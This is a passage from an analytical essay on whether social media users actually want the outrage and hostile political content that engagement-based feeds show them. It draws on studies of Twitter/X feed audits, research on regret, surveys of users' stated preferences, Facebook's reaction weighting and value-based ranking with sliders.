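Users engaged less when hostile posts disappeared in the first experiment, and felt worse in the second. These results are roughly what a defender of revealed preference would predict, and they count against the view that hostile posts capture attention and only harm their readers. But they don't show that users wanted hostility. The filter also made people lonelier, and the researchers suggest that toxic posts often carry news of what friends and allies care about. On X, 44% of the toxic political posts in partisans' feeds favoured the user's own party, 15% favoured the other party, and the rest were unclear, so people may have missed their own side's anger more than they missed their opponents.

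### Wanting the argument

Some people may value confronting opponents. The cyclist who answers the bridge post because she thinks false claims should be corrected might be glad that X showed it to her. The confrontation experiments don't rule this out, because someone who values correcting falsehoods would also comment more about vaccines than about smartphones, and would respond more readily to a call to action than to a list of facts. She could also be outraged, since people can be angry at a claim and still be glad of the chance to rebut it.

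Invented numbers for the value of a post to two users show why their replies can't settle the matter:

| | Never sees the post | Sees it and ignores it | Sees it and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoked user | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| User who values the argument | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Two users may both reply to a post because they prefer replying to ignoring it. But the one it provoked would be better off never seeing it, while the other would miss it if it were removed.

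Some people may engage with posts that anger them out of a sense of duty. A user might find every exchange unpleasant and still want to see the posts because she thinks somebody should answer them. Hiding the posts would make her feel better but frustrate that preference, so even an accurate measure of her mood would not reveal it.

The most direct test would be to offer the choice in advance. Researchers could find people who often reply to opponents, tell them what a filter would hide, and let them decide, away from their feeds, whether to switch it on for a month. Asking them to pay a small amount for either choice would show how strongly they felt. Users who reply because they are provoked should be willing to pay for the filter, while those who value the argument should pay to avoid it. The 2022 experiment came close, since participants put a price on keeping the extension, but they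 didn't know what it hid, and it hid rude posts from every side. A filter that tests this question would have to hide opposing posts, including polite ones.

Researchers could also check whether people seek out opponents once their feeds stop showing them any. In the experiment that measured anxiety and depression, participants could choose accounts to follow, and some were offered one that posted toxic political content. The researchers found no sign of active demand for such accounts. That counts slightly against the idea that people want hostility, but keen debaters may not want to argue with an account that posts abuse.

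Delaying replies by an hour would be less useful. It would probably stop replies that people write on impulse, but the cyclist would still send the one she wrote over lunch, because she had thought about it. Yet she might prefer a feed in which nobody had demanded her removal from the bridge.

The answer may also vary from one post to another. Someone might enjoy arguing about politics with her brother but hate being drawn into the same argument by a stranger. The extra weight X gives to replies to friends would suit her. It would suit the cyclist less if she spends her lunch breaks answering strangers and would want to know what they say about her bridge.

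## Whether users want outrage content, and whether they regret engaging with it

Suppose the cyclist tells a friend that she regrets the whole business of the bridge post. She might mean any of four things:

- She doesn't want to see posts like it.
- Reading it made her feel worse.
- She thinks X shouldn't promote such posts.
- She wishes she hadn't replied.

Strictly speaking, only her wish that she hadn't replied is regret, because it is the only complaint about something she did. People arguing about social media often treat evidence for one of these complaints as evidence for the others, but a person can have any of them alone. A nurse may want to see every post about hospital closures, even though each one makes her angry. A man may love watching strangers argue about parking and still think a company does harm by showing such arguments to millions. Someone may be glad to know what her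 opponents write but regret one reply she sent them.

### Ten tweets from each feed

An audit by Milli and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, asked users about the posts themselves, whereas Epstein and colleagues compared posts with users' values. In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, covering the page so that nobody could read them early. The team also collected the first ten from each person's reverse-chronological feed. On average, two or three tweets appeared in both sets.

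Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. Some people took part again in later rounds, which gave the team 1,730 pairs of feeds.

| | Wanted, chronological | Wanted, ranked | Unwanted, chronological | Unwanted, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 63% | 65% | 13% | 13% |
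| Political tweets | 60% | 56% | 16% | 22% |

Milli and colleagues scored each "yes" as 1, each "indifferent" as 0 and each "no" as −1. The ranked feed's average score was slightly higher than the chronological feed's, by 0.023, as if about two in every hundred tweets had changed from "indifferent" to "yes". For political tweets, the ranked feed's average was lower by 0.065, as if six or seven in every hundred had changed from "yes" to "indifferent". In standard deviations of users' average scores for the chronological feed, the ranked feed did 0.06 better overall and 0.18 worse on political tweets.

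Either score alone could easily mislead someone. A company that saw only the overall score would learn that its ranking gives people slightly more of what they want, and would have no reason to examine politics separately. A critic who saw only the political score might tell the company to scrap the ranking, which would make the rest of the feed worse.

By a rough calculation, users wanted about 68% of the non-political tweets in the ranked feed, against 63% in the chronological one. The estimate depends on how many tweets were political. Readers found hostility towards the other political side in about 9% of all the chronological tweets and 37% of the political ones. Since the audit counted non-political tweets as free of such hostility, a little under a quarter of the chronological tweets must have been political. The same calculation gives a little over a quarter for the ranked feed. So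 the ranking apparently improved the selection of non-political tweets while making the selection of political ones worse. That would make sense if people mostly engage with non-political tweets, such as jokes, because they like them, but often engage with political tweets because they dislike them.

The audit doesn't show that people dislike political tweets. Even in the ranked feed, they wanted more than twice as many as they rejected.

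It also doesn't show what they disliked about the extra tweets they rejected. Readers saw at least slight anger in 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and hostility towards the other side in 44%, compared with 37%. But the ranked feed also showed left-leaning users more political tweets from opponents. Right-leaning tweets made up 16% of the political tweets they saw there, compared with 8% in the chronological feed, while right-leaning users saw the same share of left-leaning tweets in both feeds, 21%. So a left-leaning user might reject a calm tweet about tax because she disagrees with it.

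When Milli and colleagues rebuilt the feed from users' answers, the new feed had less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much as before towards the other side. People seem to have objected more to being the target of anger than to anger itself. If so, many users do want outrage when it comes from their own side.

Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in participants' ranked feeds and 151 times in their chronological ones, a far bigger gap than for any other account. The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that Twitter had changed its code to boost his tweets, which he denied. If the report was right, part of the difference between the feeds came from that change rather than from predicting engagement.

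The participants were also younger than American Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national election survey). They spent about half an hour rating every tweet in turn, whereas an ordinary user could have scrolled past most of the ones she didn't want. Twitter has also changed its ranking many times since February 2023.

### Angrier, and slightly happier

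The same survey asked how each tweet made people feel, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). People reported more of every emotion the survey covered when shown the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave people happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings and keep the ones that bring users back. The next table gives the effect of the ranked feed in standard deviations.

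| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the reader saw in the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's sadness | +0.09 | Not significant |
| Reader's anxiety | +0.12 | Not significant |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | Not significant |

Tweets in the ranked feed were more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. They also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17, and a little better about their own, by 0.08. Readers might have misjudged how angry an author was, so the team gave the same questions about the tweets to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4's answers also indicated more anger and hostility in the ranked feed.

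The effects on readers' moods are clear but small in absolute terms. Average anger rose from 0.31 to 0.41 on the five-point scale, and four in five of the ranked tweets did not make their readers angry at all. Average happiness rose by nearly as much, from 0.94 to 1.03, so the ranked feed seems to have stirred more emotion in general. Anger rose without any clear gain in happiness only among the political tweets.

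A tweet can make people angry without making them wish they hadn't seen it. A nurse who reads that her hospital will close is angry about the closure, but she would be angrier to learn of it a month late. The audit's averages don't show how many of the tweets that angered people were ones they wanted to see.

People's feelings straight after reading a tweet also don't reveal much about the longer run. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram, led by the political scientist Andrew Guess, in which changing how the feed ranked posts had no significant effect on people's hostility towards the other party within three months. And when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts for six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse. Someone could be irritated by a post when they read it and still be worse off, weeks later, in a feed that hid all such posts.

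### What people think should spread

The audit measured anger and political hostility, which overlap with outrage but aren't the same thing. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje, Robertson and colleagues (2024) asked about moral outrage by name. They surveyed 511 people who matched the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants thought that moral outrage, divisive content, negative content and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't. They thought that accurate, nuanced and educational content should go viral but probably wouldn't. These views varied little with people's politics, age or social media use.

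Such broad agreement is unusual, and it is evidence against the idea that the public is content with what spreads. But Rathje and colleagues asked what should reach everybody, and people can answer that as citizens without describing their own tastes. Someone who loves quarrels about parking could sincerely say that such quarrels should not go viral.

The labels also make it easier for people to agree. Hardly anyone will say that inaccurate posts should spread, but people disagree about which labels fit which posts. If the cyclist writes an angry post about a missing railing on the bridge, she may consider it accurate and educational, while the stranger who wants cyclists banned sees only outrage. Both could still give the same survey answers. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about actual tweets, but that meant they couldn't ask about outrage in particular.

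People may also overestimate how much toxic content and false information is on social media. Tech Newsday's *Americans vastly overestimate how toxic social media really is, study finds* (2025) reports on research by Angela Lee, Eric Neumann and colleagues, who asked 1,090 American adults how often users post highly toxic content or share false information. Their answers were far higher than the platforms' data showed. This is a reason for caution about what people believe goes viral, though what they think *should* go viral doesn't depend on how much toxicity they imagine there is. Rathje's own earlier work gives some support to their beliefs about what does go viral. In an interview for *Guilty as Charged*, a podcast of the Association for Psychological Science, he describes finding, in data from American politicians' Facebook and Twitter accounts, that hostility towards the other party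 predicted which posts spread.

Many widely shared posts aren't widely liked, which Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) call the "paradox of virality" in *The Psychology of Virality*. They take this as evidence that what people share doesn't reveal what they prefer.

The paradox has two possible explanations. Suppose a thousand people see each of two posts. Fifty share an attack on cyclists, which 600 dislike, and ten share a guide to pruning apple trees, which 700 like, so the attack spreads five times as fast. Perhaps the fifty people who shared the attack love it. Their shares would then reveal their own preferences, and the mistake would be to treat them as a sample of the thousand. Or perhaps some of the fifty dislike it too and shared it to show their friends how bad things have become. Only then would a share be misleading about the preferences of the person who made it. The gap between sharing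 and liking, measured across everyone, is the same in both cases.

### Posts that people wish they hadn't written

Most direct measures of online regret concern what people have posted. In a May 2021 survey of American adults who used Twitter, 21% said they had posted something there that they later regretted sharing, and 78% said they hadn't (Pew Research Center, 2021). *Internet Regrets Hit One In Five Americans Who Post on Social Media* (Patrick, 2011), an ABC News report, gave a similar figure ten years earlier, with 18% of Americans regretting something they had posted online. The two surveys asked different people about different things, so we can't infer a trend from them.

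One in five is a large share of people, but the posts they regret could be a tiny share of all posts, since somebody with 5,000 tweets and one regret counts the same as somebody who regrets half of what she writes. Pew also didn't ask what the regretted post was about. It might have been a cruel reply to a stranger, a photograph of an ex-boyfriend or a wrong prediction about football.

Lee's (2023) reanalysis of the Pew data, *Why do Tweeters regret sharing?*, is slightly more relevant to outrage. It compared users by their main reason for being on Twitter. The odds of having regretted a tweet were 2.1 times as high among those who were there mainly to express their opinions as among those who came for entertainment. Odds are the chance that something happened divided by the chance that it didn't. If 20% of the entertainment group had regretted a tweet (odds of 0.25), about 34% of the opinion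 group would have (odds of 0.525).

That fits the idea that people come to regret arguing, but it could also be that people who use Twitter to express opinions post more, presumably, and so have more chances to regret something. Lee's model doesn't adjust for how often people posted. The opinion group was also small, at about 7% of the 2,045 people in the analysis. The model classified 78.5% of people correctly, but guessing that nobody had any regrets would do about as well, because 78% of Pew's respondents said they had none.

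Geusens and Vranken (2021), in *Drink, Share, and Comment; Wait, What Did I Just Do?*, studied a kind of post that people are known to regret. They interviewed 29 people aged 19 to 25 who were sorry they had shared posts about alcohol, some of which showed drunkenness. Interviews like these can explain why people regret a post and how they cope, but not how common the regret is, because the researchers chose only people who had it. Frankow, Bayor and colleagues (2025), in *Regret on Social Network Sites*, still call regret on these sites "under-explored".

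Most evidence on what people regret *viewing* is about time spent. Ahmed and colleagues found that people regretted sessions that ran longer than they had intended, but this measure doesn't distinguish outrage from other content. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* project did cover content, by having volunteers report videos they wished they hadn't watched. But people who volunteer to report regrets are a poor sample for estimating how often everyone else has them, and a regretted video isn't necessarily an outrageous one.

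Over a longer period, time on social media doesn't seem to be among people's worst regrets. Marginal Revolution's *Do teens regret their social media use?* (2026) reprints Chris Ferguson's account of a study by the Irish researcher Eoin Whelan. Whelan surveyed 389 people aged 20 to 24 who had used social media as teenagers, and gave them a list of 20 things they might regret about those years. Spending too much time on social media came 13th. Regretting it also didn't predict how satisfied people were with their lives now, whereas regretting not working harder at school did.

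A ranking doesn't show how strong each regret is, since people might deeply regret all 20 things. But comparing regrets is better than asking about social media alone, because almost any answer above zero can then sound alarming. The top regret was not having stuck up for oneself. Whelan wasn't asking about online arguments, but a user who scrolls past every insult might come to have that regret too.

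None of these studies estimates how often people regret engaging with a post because it outraged them. A study that did would have to ask people who had replied to such posts whether they later wished they hadn't, and compare their answers with what people say about replying to posts they enjoyed. Without that comparison, even a high rate of regret would be hard to interpret, because people may also regret many of their friendly replies.

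### Last week's regrets and old ones

Suppose somebody did that study. The answer might still depend on how long the researchers waited before asking.

People usually assume that those who give in to temptation will be sorry later. Keinan and Kivetz, in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that over a long enough period the opposite is often true. Hyperopia is the medical word for long-sightedness, and they use it for the habit of resisting pleasure too much. In one study they asked 63 people at an airport and in a city park to recall a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some recalled a choice from the previous week and others one from at least five years before. They rated how much they regretted it now, from 1 for no regret to 7 for a lot:

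| | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at having chosen work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Regret at having chosen pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Keinan and Kivetz attribute the change to two feelings, guilt and a sense of missing out. When the choice was further in the past, people who had chosen pleasure felt much less guilty about it, and people who had chosen work felt more strongly that they had missed out.

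With about 16 people in each group, these averages are rough. The participants also picked their own examples, and may have picked the ones that were easiest to remember. Someone recalling a time five years ago when they chose work over pleasure may think of missing a friend's wedding, while someone recalling last week may think of an ordinary evening at the office.

Another of their studies largely avoids this problem because it asked students about their winter break, which all of them had. Those who thought about the break that had just ended tended to wish they had studied, worked or saved more. Those who thought about the previous year's break tended to wish they had travelled, spent and enjoyed themselves more. A group of 24 alumni, looking back 40 years, leaned even further towards wishing they had enjoyed themselves more.

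People expect their regrets to change in this way if someone makes them think about it. Keinan and Kivetz asked train travellers to imagine choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Only 27% expected to regret the fruit more than the cake a day later, but 78% did when they imagined looking back after five years. With no date in the question, the figure was 24%. So users who see "Will you regret this?" in an app will probably have the near future in mind when they answer.

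Asking people how they will feel about a choice can also change what they choose. In a lottery with real prizes, students chose between a $30 voucher for a chemist's and a subscription to a nightlife magazine. About a third of those who first thought about how they would feel the next day chose the magazine, compared with about two-thirds of those who thought about how they would feel in ten years. Neither group was obviously more mistaken. A researcher who uses regret to find out what people really want must therefore first decide when people should look back on their choice, just as somebody using Ferreira's method must decide when to question the cyclist.

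The implications for outrage are much less clear. Keinan and Kivetz studied desserts, holidays and parties, and they accept that smokers and compulsive shoppers probably do come to regret indulging. Their theory also requires someone to say which option is the indulgence. If the cyclist replies to the bridge post on impulse, then scrolling past it is the act of restraint, and in five years she might regret not speaking up. If she replies out of duty while her colleagues eat lunch in the sun, then lunch is the indulgence, and the theory predicts that she will come to regret replying. Most likely she will have forgotten the post, and people can't regret what they don't remember, however many lunch breaks they spent on it.

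### When a good decision leaves regrets

Regret has some value as evidence. By the next day, the cyclist knows how the exchange went and no longer feels the urge to answer, so she is closer to having full information and self-control than when she replied.

But what she knows the next day includes luck. Suppose that nine times out of ten a reply goes well and is worth 2 to her, and that one time in ten a crowd of strangers insults her, which costs her 8. On average, a reply is worth

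$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 8 = 1$$

By her own standards, she is right to reply. Yet if she regrets every reply that goes badly, the chance that she will have at least one regret after twenty replies is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If a user is asked whether she has *ever* regretted a reply, as Pew asked about tweets, she will probably say yes. Her answer would be true but a bad reason to stop her from replying.

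A defender of full-information accounts could say that full information removes luck. Had she known that the crowd was coming, she would have kept quiet that day, so her considered preference was not to reply. That seems right about this one reply, but it doesn't carry over to replies in general, and a platform has to decide what to show her before anyone knows how the exchange will go. Ferreira's question, whether she would want to make the same choice again in the same circumstances, fits the case better if those circumstances include her not knowing about the crowd. She can then regret how the exchange turned out and still say yes.

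Mood also affects regret. Participants in the Twitter audit reported their anger and their preferences in the same survey, so some may have said they didn't want more tweets like the one they were shown mainly because they were still angry, and might have answered differently an hour later.

Other people's opinions may affect regret even more. The cyclist may be bothered for weeks by a fair reply that annoyed her friends, yet feel splendid about a cruel one that got 300 likes from her own side. Her lack of regret wouldn't show that the cruel reply was a good idea. People may also learn from the news what they ought to regret. Ferguson suggests that regrets about teenage social media use could result from the current panic about it. Whelan's finding that such regrets don't predict life satisfaction only weakly supports this, since people can regret wasting time even if it didn't spoil their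 lives.

Some losses never produce regret. The cyclist can regret an hour of quarrels, but she can't regret missing the film about herons because she doesn't know it exists. And if she spends a minute on each of a thousand replies when she would rather have spent it elsewhere, each loss may be too small to regret.

Regret is more convincing when it doesn't depend on how things turned out. In the essay *Don't Feed It*, a writer who answered an anti-trans post about the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, admits, "I knew better. I have known better for years." The writer held this view before replying, so hindsight can't fully explain the regret, and the case looks much like that of Harsanyi's addict. But this is one person's account, and it doesn't show how many angry replies are like this. The regret is also about replying, and the writer may still want to know what such people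 are posting, so hiding the posts could be the wrong remedy.

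## Asking users instead of watching them

Users regret a post only after seeing it, so a platform can't use that regret when deciding whether to show them the post. It can instead ask people what they want, and Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that designers of recommender systems should do this much more. They would keep the behavioural data but also ask users what a recommender is for, which ranking method they prefer, which items they want and how well the results serve them.

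Part of their argument is moral and draws on the idea of reciprocity from Ursula Franklin, who wrote about technology and society and valued the give-and-take of face-to-face conversation. Without reciprocity, users can only accept or ignore what a system gives them. The cyclist can reply to the bridge post or scroll past it, but she can't tell the company through either action that she would like fewer quarrels.

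Past behaviour is a poor guide for anyone who wants to change. Ekstrand and Willemsen mention people who want to eat better, develop new tastes in music or get the "hate-reads" out of their feeds. They cite an energy-saving recommender that orders measures by difficulty, so it can suggest turning off the lights to one person and buying an efficient washing machine to another. They also propose a "must read" flag for friends whose every post a user wants to see. But their evidence that asking improves ordinary recommendations is slight. They cite one news recommender, Buzzr, which made more useful suggestions when it took account of the feeds people had subscribed to.

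### The case against asking

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen gives the opposite advice in *Watch What Users Do, Don't Listen to What They Say*. Many frequent YouTube users, including Nielsen, complain that the site keeps recommending videos they have already seen, but users click on those repeats at a much higher rate than on new videos.

Nielsen distrusts users' answers for several reasons. People will make up an opinion when asked about something they have never thought about, which he calls the "Query Effect". Users also can't predict how much they will like a feature they haven't used, they misremember what they did, and they adjust their answers to please the person asking.

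The YouTube example is weaker than it looks, because someone may click on an old song only because it is there and takes no thought, and still wish the site had offered something unfamiliar. Nielsen also counts the clicks in favour of repeats partly because they earn YouTube more money. His point about invented opinions is more serious, because a company that surveys its users will get answers even from people who had no view beforehand.

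He concedes more than his title suggests. Logs of behaviour don't show why people act as they do, so he recommends having users think aloud while they use a product. He also describes a Tesla owner who complained to Elon Musk about having to set the time when charging should start, when he cared about the time he would drive off. A log of the owner's settings would not have revealed this complaint, because he was using the controls as designed.

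### What an answer can miss

An app could show the cyclist the bridge post and ask whether she wants to see posts like it. She would certainly notice the post, and a ranking system that might mistake an angry reply for enthusiasm couldn't misread a "no" that way. Saying "no" would also take less self-control than scrolling past. In these three respects, her answer would be better evidence of what she wants than her reply.

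Asking a user what she wants is no better than watching her clicks at correcting for what she doesn't know. She may not know that the council will vote on the ban in two weeks, or that only the stranger's posts mention the meeting. If she knew, she might want to see all of them. Harsanyi's patient Ron also lacked information when he sincerely asked for the wrong medicine.

Asking also doesn't guarantee reflection. If the question covers half her screen, she may tap "no" just to get rid of it, with much less thought than she gave the reply she wrote over lunch. And "posts like it" is as vague as "more of this" was when the system had only her clicks. She might mean the author, the subject or the tone, and a system that guesses wrong could hide all news of the bridge.

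### Twenty tweets in a new order

Milli and colleagues tested what a feed would look like if it followed such answers. Each person in their Twitter audit had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" about roughly twenty tweets. The researchers built a new feed for each person from the ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random.

Tweets in the new feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The new feed was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side rather than attacks on the other side. Readers' feelings towards the two sides didn't differ significantly between the two feeds.

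A considered preference doesn't have to be fair-minded, and many people might still choose their own side's attacks after careful thought. Asking users can still show what they want, but there is reason to doubt that it will by itself make political argument more civil.

The result also depends on which tweets were in the pool. Milli and colleagues point out that about half came from Twitter's engagement-based ranking. Users might have accepted polite tweets from the other side if the pool had held more of them.

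With only three possible answers, many tweets also tie. People wanted about two-thirds of the tweets they rated, so a typical user had said "yes" to roughly twelve or thirteen out of twenty, but the feed had room for only ten. In another version, instead of breaking ties at random, the researchers favored tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side than the existing feeds did.

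The less hostile feed was exactly as good by the users' own answers, because only tweets with equal scores had changed places. A company could therefore remove some hostility without overruling anything its users had said. Some users may have preferred the hostile tweets among those they wanted, but the survey's scale was too coarse to detect such a preference.

### Friends of another race or religion

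Research on Facebook points the other way. Snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, so Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, expected systems that learn from snap decisions to pick up the prejudice. They compared Facebook's News Feed, which learns from people scrolling fairly automatically through friends' posts, with People You May Know, which learns from people choosing friends, a more deliberate decision.

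News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. Agan and colleagues detected no such bias in People You May Know. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, users reported behaving more automatically when scrolling through posts than when looking through potential friends.

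The two systems also differ in other ways, since one shows posts and the other shows potential friends. But the researchers also ran a randomised lab experiment, described in Princeton University's *CITP Seminar*, in which more automatic behaviour led to more biased algorithms. The experiment supports their explanation better than the Facebook comparison does.

Milli and colleagues interpret this work to mean that ranking by engagement showed people more of their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preferences would show them less. But in their own audit, ranking by stated preferences showed people more of their own political side. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. A white user who notices that he skips his Black friends' posts may be ashamed and want to stop, while a Democrat who skips Republican posts may be content to continue.

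Embarrassment could produce the same pattern. Few people will tell a researcher that they would rather not see posts by friends of another race, but many will say this about friends from the other party. Their answers would then reflect what they are willing to admit, which may differ from their considered preferences. Users' choices in People You May Know are some evidence against this, because no researcher is questioning them, though their friends can see whom they choose.

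The studies also differed in who wrote the posts. The Facebook posts came from users' friends, and many of the political tweets came from strangers. A user might want to hear from friends in the other party but not from strangers who share those friends' views.

### A few answers and a great many clicks

Milli and colleagues note that platforms seldom get survey answers or taps on buttons such as "Do not recommend", so they still rank posts mainly by engagement. But a company can survey users about a small sample of posts and train a model to predict their answers about the rest.

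The simplest version looks at how people answer after each kind of behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users answer on the same scale from −1 to 1, and that a person who sees a post either likes it, replies to it or scrolls past. The predicted answer for a post is then

$$\text{predicted answer} = \sum_b P(b) \times \text{average answer after } b$$

where $P(b)$ is the probability that the user will respond with behaviour $b$. The cyclist's two posts from the first example would come out like this:

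| | Average answer | Probability, pruning guide | Probability, bridge post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reply | −0.3 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Scroll past | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| **Predicted answer** | | **0.31** | **0.07** |

The guide now ranks first, although the probabilities of a like and a reply are the same as before. The company chose the earlier weights, which counted a reply ten times as much as a like. Now the survey answers determine the weight of a reply, and a reply counts slightly against a post.

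Milli and colleagues describe a similar earlier method, which uses passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that algorithms often predict one thing, such as clicks, when their designers hope to identify another, such as preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues want algorithms to infer the mental state behind the behaviour. Survey answers, even if imperfect, provide a way to check such inferences.

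Averages can still mislead. If the cyclist values arguments about her bridge, a system that relies on other people's answers will withhold those arguments from her. A better model would consider who is replying to whom and how the same person answered before, but she will have answered very few surveys. People who answer may also differ from those who don't, perhaps because they are more patient or more annoyed.

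The workshop paper on non-engagement signals by Cunningham and colleagues reviews what companies have learned from such methods. Ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but adding survey answers about individual posts, or measures of a post's quality, can retain even more of them. One useful sign of quality is *diverse engagement*, which means that a post appeals to people who usually engage with different things. When users do use a platform's controls, their choices agree well with survey answers and other measures of quality.

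Keeping more users weakens the excuse that asking people what they want must be bad for business, though it doesn't prove that the platform serves them better. The review also found that changes in ranking can alter how often users report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom change broad measures like satisfaction or well-being much. A company therefore can't simply adjust its feed until these broad measures show that users' lives have improved, because the measures would hardly change.

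Facebook's reaction buttons were an earlier attempt to learn more from users than their clicks reveal. In 2021, Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post*, based on internal documents, that Facebook had begun in 2017 to count each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company reduced the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in 2020.

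An angry face is closer to a survey answer than a click is, since the user picks it to express a feeling. But it shows only how the post made her feel, not whether she wants more like it. Counting every angry face as five likes was a mistake in the cyclist's case if she wants no more posts like the one about the bridge. Giving angry faces no weight at all would ignore the interest of the nurse who wants every report on her hospital.

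### Coming back next week

A company can also look for lasting value without asking users. Someone who keeps using an app at midnight may be acting on impulse, but if she opens it again next week, she has had time to reflect on whether her earlier visits were worthwhile. Milli and colleagues cite a "System-2 recommender system" by Arpit Agarwal and colleagues (2024), which estimates whether recommendations fit users' deeper preferences by modeling when users return. The name refers to System 2, Kahneman's term for reflective thinking.

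The method relies on a difference in timing. An impulse to return fades quickly, but the reason to return to something valuable fades slowly. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose that an item raises a user's rate of visits by

$$\text{extra visits per day} = a \times 2^{-t/2\text{ hours}} + b \times 2^{-t/10\text{ days}}$$

where $t$ is the time since she saw it, $a$ is the strength of the impulse and $b$ the strength of the lasting value. The impulse halves every two hours and the value every ten days. Take a quarrel with $a = 8$ and $b = 0$, and a brake repair guide with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.4$:

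| | Straight after | One day later | Ten days later | Extra visits in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 8 | 0.002 | 0 | about 1 |
| Repair guide | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.2 | about 6 |

A company that looked only at what she did that same evening would promote the quarrel. But over a few weeks, the guide leads her to return about six times as often as the quarrel does.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) makes a similar assumption. In its model, better items bring a user back more often, and she eventually leaves if the items regularly fail to make up for a natural decline in her visits. Her interest also declines when she consumes too much at a stretch, so a company that cares about her visits over the long run has a reason to tell her to stop for a while.

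Return visits are closer to a considered choice than time spent is. In Kleinberg's model of the two selves, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But real people also return out of habit, as Allcott's experiment showed, and habits fade slowly, just as value does. Bao estimates that his drama viewers kept returning to an app that left them worse off.

The signal can also miss value. Once the cyclist has fixed her brake, she may have no reason to come back for months, and the most useful guide might lead to the longest absence. It is also hard to tell which post brought her back to the app. She may have seen a hundred posts on an earlier day, and the company needs data from a great many visits to work out which one made the difference.

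### Sliders for caring and tradition

Users could instead describe just once the kind of feed they want. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built feeds that rank posts by the 19 basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the weighted scores. If a user sets caring to 1 and reputation to −0.5, a post that scores 6 on caring and 4 on reputation gets $6 - 2 = 4$.

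This is the same weighted sum that X uses, with values in place of predicted actions and the user in place of the company.

In the first experiment, in March 2025, 141 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then showed each of them two versions of their own "For You" feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value the person held strongly, and asked which contained more of that value. Each person did this for four different values. They picked correctly in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. About 37% got all four right, compared with 6% expected from guessing. People recognised caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with interpersonal conformity, which means not upsetting others.

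In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, some adjusting only one and others as many as all 19. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one. Most people allowed to use every slider chose weights that matched their questionnaire answers, but only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.39.

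The order of posts in the new feeds had almost no relation to their order on X. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of posts that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, which means about 53% of pairs were in the same order and 47% were reversed. The researchers conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see.

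That conclusion goes beyond what the experiments tested. Participants had to tell the feeds apart, and could earn a small bonus for getting every answer right, but the experiments didn't test whether people preferred the new feed or were better off with it. Somebody can correctly identify a feed full of caring posts and still find it dull. X's order may also reflect things the sliders leave out, such as whether a post is funny or comes from a close friend.

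Sliders have an advantage over questions about single posts, because people set them away from temptation and with their general aims in mind. But they are also more abstract. The cyclist has to guess what a weight of 0.75 on tradition will do to her feed, and she may want posts about security only when they concern her bridge. The second experiment gave people some of the missing information by showing them how each setting affected their own feed before they settled on it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people describe such conditions in ordinary language, which would be more flexible, but the cyclist would still need to know what she wanted.

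### Only the accounts people follow

A reverse-chronological feed avoids most of this by relying on one kind of deliberate choice, which accounts to follow. Following an account takes more thought than lingering on a post, but it is a very coarse instruction. If the cyclist follows a newspaper that posts forty times a day and a sister who posts twice a month, she will probably miss her sister's posts. She also can't ask for her sister's holiday photographs without getting her opinions on parking. Even so, people in the Twitter audit preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those in the ranked feed.

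The best evidence on how the two feeds affect people comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a seven-week experiment on X in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, and 4,965 completed the experiment. Beforehand, 76% used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% had switched to the chronological one, so the researchers could measure what happens when people start using the ranked feed and when they stop.

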